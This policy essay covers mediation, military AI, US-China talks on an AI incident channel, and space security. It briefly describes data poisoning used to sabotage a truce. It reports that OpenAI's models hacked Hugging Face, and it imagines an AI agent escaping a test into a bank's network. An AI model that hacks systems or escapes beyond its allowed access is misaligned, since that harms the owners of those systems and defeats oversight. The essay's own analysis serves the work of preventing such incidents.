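A mediator who pastes notes from a private meeting into a commercial chatbot has shared them with a company, and perhaps with any government that can compel or hack it. Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), which draws on consultations with mediators and technologists, lists confidentiality, bias and "hallucinations" (false answers that AI models sometimes invent) among the problems that need solving. It also warns against using technology to shortcut the slow work of building relationships between enemies.

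*Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) examines how volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, which are local aid groups, use generative AI during the war. Many people in war zones will use whatever AI tools are available, and general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT are much easier to obtain than specialised systems, although their developers did not design them for conflicts.

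Dependence on suppliers is another concern. The Israeli-Palestinian dialogue relied on Remesh, OpenAI and Google, and any of these companies could raise its prices or withdraw a product during a peace process. Kristoffer Lidén of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) brought up the growing influence of technology providers at a webinar in April 2026, according to PRIO's *Can AI make peace mediation more inclusive?* (2026). The Swedish Dialogue Institute's *Tech-Enabled Peace, Ending Wars, and Winning the Peace* (2026) reports that speakers at a peacebuilding forum in Bologna the next month asked whose interests these tools serve.

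Some peacebuilders are building their own tools in response. *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) describes work with practitioners in Kenya and Sudan to develop open-source text classifiers, which sort messages into categories. Peacebuilders can inspect and run open-source software without depending on one supplier. But somebody has to pay for its upkeep, and a classifier can do far less than a commercial chatbot.

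### Automated weapons during a truce

Mediators have a particular reason to worry about automated weapons, which could break a truce without anyone ordering an attack. Suppose two navies are observing a ceasefire when one side's autonomous patrol boat mistakes a fishing vessel for an attacker and sinks it. The boat's government blames a software error, but the other side cannot tell whether this is true. The boat's records might settle the question, but the navy will not want to reveal how its weapons identify targets.

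The parties would do better to agree on precautions beforehand, such as keeping autonomous vessels away from the ceasefire line or requiring a person to approve every shot. Distance is much easier to monitor, because observers can see where a boat is but not how its software is set.

At the Centre for International Law's webinar, Martin Wählisch of the University of Birmingham warned that a "human in the loop" can be a false comfort if that person only confirms results they cannot question. Samuel White, who works on military law, said that AI targeting tools can speed up decisions, but that errors and the difficulty of explaining the tools' output are serious problems. He also described data poisoning, in which someone changes a system's behaviour by altering the data it learns from, without the user noticing. Someone who wanted a truce to fail could use this to make one side's weapons break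 it.

### The obstacles to regulation

Participants in 2023 thought regulation faced a "structural problem of speed", because technology was developing faster than the political debate. They also thought proposals could stall between states that already had the technology and states that lacked it and wanted a ban. They described the UN's discussions as difficult, while quieter talks had brought the major powers together.

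By November 2026 the division between states looked like the bigger problem. At a UN conference on conventional weapons that month, countries agreed to more talks on autonomous weapons but made no firm commitment to restrict them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favour of binding rules by the middle of the conference. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. More time for debate would probably not have been enough, since so many states had already made up their minds.

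The other obstacle participants named was a lack of expertise. One spoke of "haves and have nots in terms of access to the discourse", meaning that many states lack the knowledge to propose rules or even to vote on them. To apply a rule that humans must control weapons, for example, engineers would need to know how long an operator has to decide, what information the operator sees and what the weapon does if it loses contact. A small foreign ministry may have nobody who can tell whether a draft rule answers these questions. Participants suggested involving computer scientists, lawyers, ethicists and civil society groups, among others, but had not settled whom to bring in or when.

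The debate has since become more open. The UN now has a forum on AI governance that all states can join, but governments and companies still disagree about the risks and who should set the safeguards, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). OKFN's *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026) announced a course for mediators, and the AI Negotiation Forum, an online event planned for January 2027, began surveying practitioners about AI in October 2026. A course can teach mediators which questions to ask, but a small state negotiating over weapons will still need engineers it trusts to assess the answers.

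## Outer space and AI as issues between major powers

Participants in the Forum's 2023 AI session mentioned quiet talks between major powers. Those talks also involved leading companies and focused on possible guardrails for AI. By November 2026 China and the United States were planning an official channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. HD staff want a similar channel for outer space, where the two countries reportedly rely on email to avoid collisions. Such channels can stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but only if governments know what their companies' systems have done and are willing to admit it.

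### Quiet talks between China and the United States

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's 2023 report does not name the powers or companies, but participants were almost certainly thinking of China and the United States, since they described the talks as bilateral and the relationship as highly competitive. They also said that transparency was limited and that politics could prevent any practical result.

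At least one such dialogue was already under way. Since about 2019, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) had been bringing together experts on AI and national security. Two private foundations funded the meetings, which took place in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

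In August 2024 the group published a glossary of AI terms. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped show where the two sides' views of risk diverged. If one government used "autonomous weapon" for any weapon that picks its own targets, and the other used it only for weapons that nobody can switch off, they could sign the same ban but prohibit different things.

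Official talks started more slowly. The American and Chinese governments first met on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). They agreed to try again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). In September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The talks did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

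The public statements that week were hard to reconcile. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China agreed. Hours later Xi Jinping, standing beside him, said AI must always remain under human control. China's commerce ministry called the new talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had met in Geneva two years earlier. Five days later, a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

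On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China planned to set up a channel for AI incidents. The talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before their release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported. A warning will achieve little if it goes to a finance official who cannot contact AI laboratories or military commanders.

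Even so, the bilateral talks look more promising than a global treaty. In July 2026 Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, conceded that a convention on military AI was unrealistic for now, according to the South China Morning Post. He wanted China and the United States to discuss a moratorium on crossing dangerous technical thresholds, which scientists would define.

It is unclear whether the informal talks helped bring about the official ones. Seven years of expert meetings had given both countries people who knew the subject and each other. But OpenAI's models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, that summer, and this may have been a stronger motive for official talks.

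### The countries that were missing

One participant in 2023 said a big piece was missing without countries such as Türkiye, India and the UAE. None of the three is publicly known to have joined the Chinese-American talks. The planned channel would connect only Washington and Beijing, so it would be of little direct use if an American model running in a data centre in Abu Dhabi disrupted a port in India.

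In September 2025 the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) brought military and foreign ministry officials from 12 states to Geneva to discuss military AI. *Mitigating War, Pursuing Peace* (2026), HD's annual report for 2025, says they came from the Gulf, Asia, Europe and Latin America but does not name the states. HD also helped senior Chinese and Indian experts set up a study group on cybersecurity, whose recommendations then went to a higher level for review.

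China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries in July 2026. Pakistan was a founding member, but no major Western democracy joined, according to Roytburg. If more separate groups like this form, a country could belong to several without ever discussing AI with both major powers at once.

The Forum could bring more of these countries together. Its guests in 2025 included a minister of state from the UAE, Türkiye's deputy foreign minister, Indian foreign policy specialists and a senior official of the Chinese Communist Party. However, the only serving American official on the guest list was an adviser on Sudan.

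### Crowded orbits

The 2025 session on space was called "The race to outer space: what role for mediation?". David Lanz, HD's deputy director for policy and mediation support, wrote the two paragraphs about it in Buiduong et al. He wrote that a war on Earth could spread to satellites, or an accident in orbit could raise tensions on Earth, so the major powers needed practical measures to build confidence. He added that informal dialogue could help them agree on these measures and complement the UN's work.

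The guest list included Wang Guoyu, who heads an academy of space policy and law in Beijing; Natália Archinard, who works on space at the Swiss foreign ministry; and Daniel Porras of the company Rogue Space Systems. They probably attended the session. Nobody on the list was from SpaceX, which operates more satellites than anyone else.

The background paper, *Expanding our orbit* by Alisha Anand and Adam Cooper of HD, puts the number of active satellites at over 12,000, four times as many as five years earlier, and cites a projection of more than 60,000 in 2030. About 89 per cent of active satellites are commercial, and about 60 per cent belong to SpaceX's Starlink network. In the first half of 2024, Starlink satellites made roughly 50,000 manoeuvres to avoid collisions, or about 275 a day. These figures come from different sources and dates.

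Many spacecraft are dual-use, meaning they can serve civilian and military purposes. A craft with a robotic arm can repair a satellite or damage it, and one built to harpoon debris could also harpoon a working spacecraft. Other countries that see such a craft approach cannot tell what its operator intends. In March 2025 the US Space Force said that five Chinese satellites had practised "dogfighting" in orbit, which Chinese media disputed.

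Governments have also left unclear which acts they would treat as an attack. Blowing up a satellite would probably count, but jamming its signal for an hour might not. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but does not define a weapon or harmful interference. More than 120 states supported a 2014 UN resolution against being the first to place weapons in space, but the United States did not. More than 150 supported a 2022 resolution against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth, but China and Russia did not.

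China and the United States held an official dialogue on space safety in Washington in May 2016, according to Space War's *China, U.S. hold first dialogue on outer space safety* (2016). These exchanges later lapsed as relations worsened, and War on the Rocks' *Renew Space Dialogue with China* argued for resuming them.

### When a satellite fails

Suppose two rival navies are facing each other at sea, and one suddenly loses the satellite that connects its ships. An hour earlier, the rival's inspection craft passed close to the satellite. The cause could be a solar storm, debris, a faulty part, a cyberattack or the craft itself. The navy's government has to decide within hours whether this is the start of an attack, and it has nobody to call. If it wrongly decides that it is under attack and jams the rival's satellites, it may start a conflict.

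Anand and Cooper propose several measures that could help at different points. Rules for close approaches would apply before the failure. For instance, they might require the rival to keep a minimum distance or give two days' notice of an inspection. An announced visit would look less suspicious, and an unannounced one would give the other government a reason to complain before anything broke. But rules will not stop a government that has decided to attack, and rules about distance do not cover jamming or hacking from the ground.

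Shared data would help the government work out what had happened. Tracking records could show how close the craft came and whether any known debris crossed the satellite's path. Measurements of solar activity could help show how likely it was that a storm was the cause. In February 2025 the UAE proposed a UN expert group on this kind of monitoring. However, a lot of debris is too small to track, and radar can't detect a faulty part or a malicious command. The satellite's owner might have better evidence but be unwilling to share it because it would reveal how a military system works.

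A crisis line would help once the government was deciding how to respond. The rival could explain what its craft had been doing and move it away. Moving it would be more convincing, because the government could check that it had moved. A call might also give engineers time to recover the satellite. But the rival could lie or not answer, and a denial would be hard to check without shared data. A discreet message after a cyberattack has the same weakness.

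Anand and Cooper propose starting with information sharing and communication channels, then developing procedures for a crisis. This order is sensible because neither government has to give up a weapon to begin.

Other organisations have already tried informal dialogue on space. At a July 2025 meeting of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), experts wanted transparency and verification to become standard but said that distrust was holding back progress, according to GCSP's *Space Security Dialogue 2025* (2025). GCSP's *Space Security Dialogue* reports that experts at an earlier meeting found that the major space powers did not even agree on what the problem was. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI held a closed workshop with British, Chinese, European and American experts in October 2025 and another in Beijing the following February. HD is joining a field in which experts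 already have many proposals but governments have adopted few.

### How far the argument applies to AI

The 2025 report also includes an interview with representatives of the two hosts, who answered a question about mediation's role in climate change, AI governance and the race in space. Katia Papagianni, HD's director for policy and mediation support, called mediation "a small but significant tool within bigger toolboxes". She said it could bring diplomats, scientists and other experts together to discuss risks in AI and space frankly and find possible solutions. Her examples of success all concerned climate change, such as helping communities in Nigeria and the Sahel to share natural resources.

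Andreas Kravik, state secretary at the Norwegian foreign ministry, said Norway would adapt to new technology but keep its usual approach, which includes discretion, long-term commitment, and a willingness to talk to everyone and take political risks. This approach would help bring parties to talks, but he did not explain what they should negotiate about AI or space.

AI incidents can be as ambiguous as a satellite failure. For example, a Chinese bank might find an American company's AI agent inside its network and not know whether it had escaped from a test or whether a criminal or an intelligence service had sent it. A quick call from Washington offering to shut the agent down could prevent retaliation. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this scenario plausible.

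The other two measures are harder to apply to AI. Several countries can track the same satellite, but the records of what an AI agent did may be stored on one company's servers. The nearest equivalent to a rule on close approaches would be a promise to keep AI agents away from certain systems, such as hospitals and nuclear command networks. Geiss said countries broadly agreed on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but outsiders cannot watch an agent approach a network as they can watch a spacecraft. The crisis line is the easiest measure to apply to AI, and China and the United States have chosen to start with it.

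### What informal talks can and cannot do

The best argument for informal talks is that experts can work through a hypothetical accident without committing their governments or revealing official plans. They can also keep meeting when official contact stops. The Brookings dialogue had been running for seven years by July 2026, according to Brookings, while the official AI talks were inactive between 2024 and 2026. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) considered such meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI.

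Anand and Cooper add that informal talks can cover subjects that the UN divides between separate bodies. One body discusses the safety of spacecraft and another discusses security, although a collision with debris from a weapons test involves both.

A government can warn others only about incidents it has heard about, and a private company may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits or losing customers. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting at the UN Security Council, according to Roytburg. His support is useful, but a channel between governments would be much more reliable if the law required every major developer to report serious incidents to its own government within hours.

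Verification is also weak. If Beijing sends no alerts for a year, Washington will not know whether there were no incidents or China hid them, and Beijing will have the same problem with Washington. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that countries should first make small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then create a global alert system. Bessent's plan begins with alerts, which demand less of countries and so are easier to agree on but will provide less reassurance.

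Some governments benefit from ambiguity. A government that jams satellites and blames the interference on the weather will not want better data on the cause. Vague red lines can also deter attacks, since a government that promises to retaliate only if a satellite is destroyed shows its rivals that they can safely jam it. Informal talks may help because officials can hint at a limit in private without announcing which actions fall below it.

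Safety talks can also serve other purposes. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing a good reason to say little. Pakistan warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Better procedures will not remove these suspicions. Accidents are still a realistic place to begin, because even a government that likes ambiguity has reason to avoid starting a war by mistake.

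### HD's work between retreats

Talks between major powers on outer space and AI need more than one short session a year. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) can sustain them through its programmes, which include one on AI and other emerging technologies and, since 2025, one on outer space. HD says the AI programme covers both military and civilian uses.

Its most detailed recent result comes from four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. In one scenario, a military AI system mistook a civilian ship for a threat, and the countries involved had no standard way to communicate about it. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the meetings, recommends exchanging information about incidents and slowing AI-assisted decisions enough for people to exercise judgement. It also recommends inviting defence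 and foreign policy officials as observers, which would be useful because the people who would have to slow those decisions work for governments.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) also spent two years consulting Chinese, American and other experts on a draft code of conduct for military AI. HD says they included former officials with backgrounds in intelligence and weapons design. Its *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems* reports that the experts agreed that considering restrictions like those in the code could make military systems safer, which is well short of a commitment to adopt them.

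HD's annual report for 2025 describes the first expert dialogue between South Korea and Japan on governing military AI. In a separate regional dialogue on cyber threats, states agreed on guidelines for assessing how well they protect satellite navigation. The listed subjects of HD's Chinese-American meetings that year were maritime security, military rivalry, trade and nuclear risks, but not AI.

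The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's closing summary of the 2026 Forum does not mention technology either. The Centre promised a full report for that autumn but does not appear to have published it by early December.
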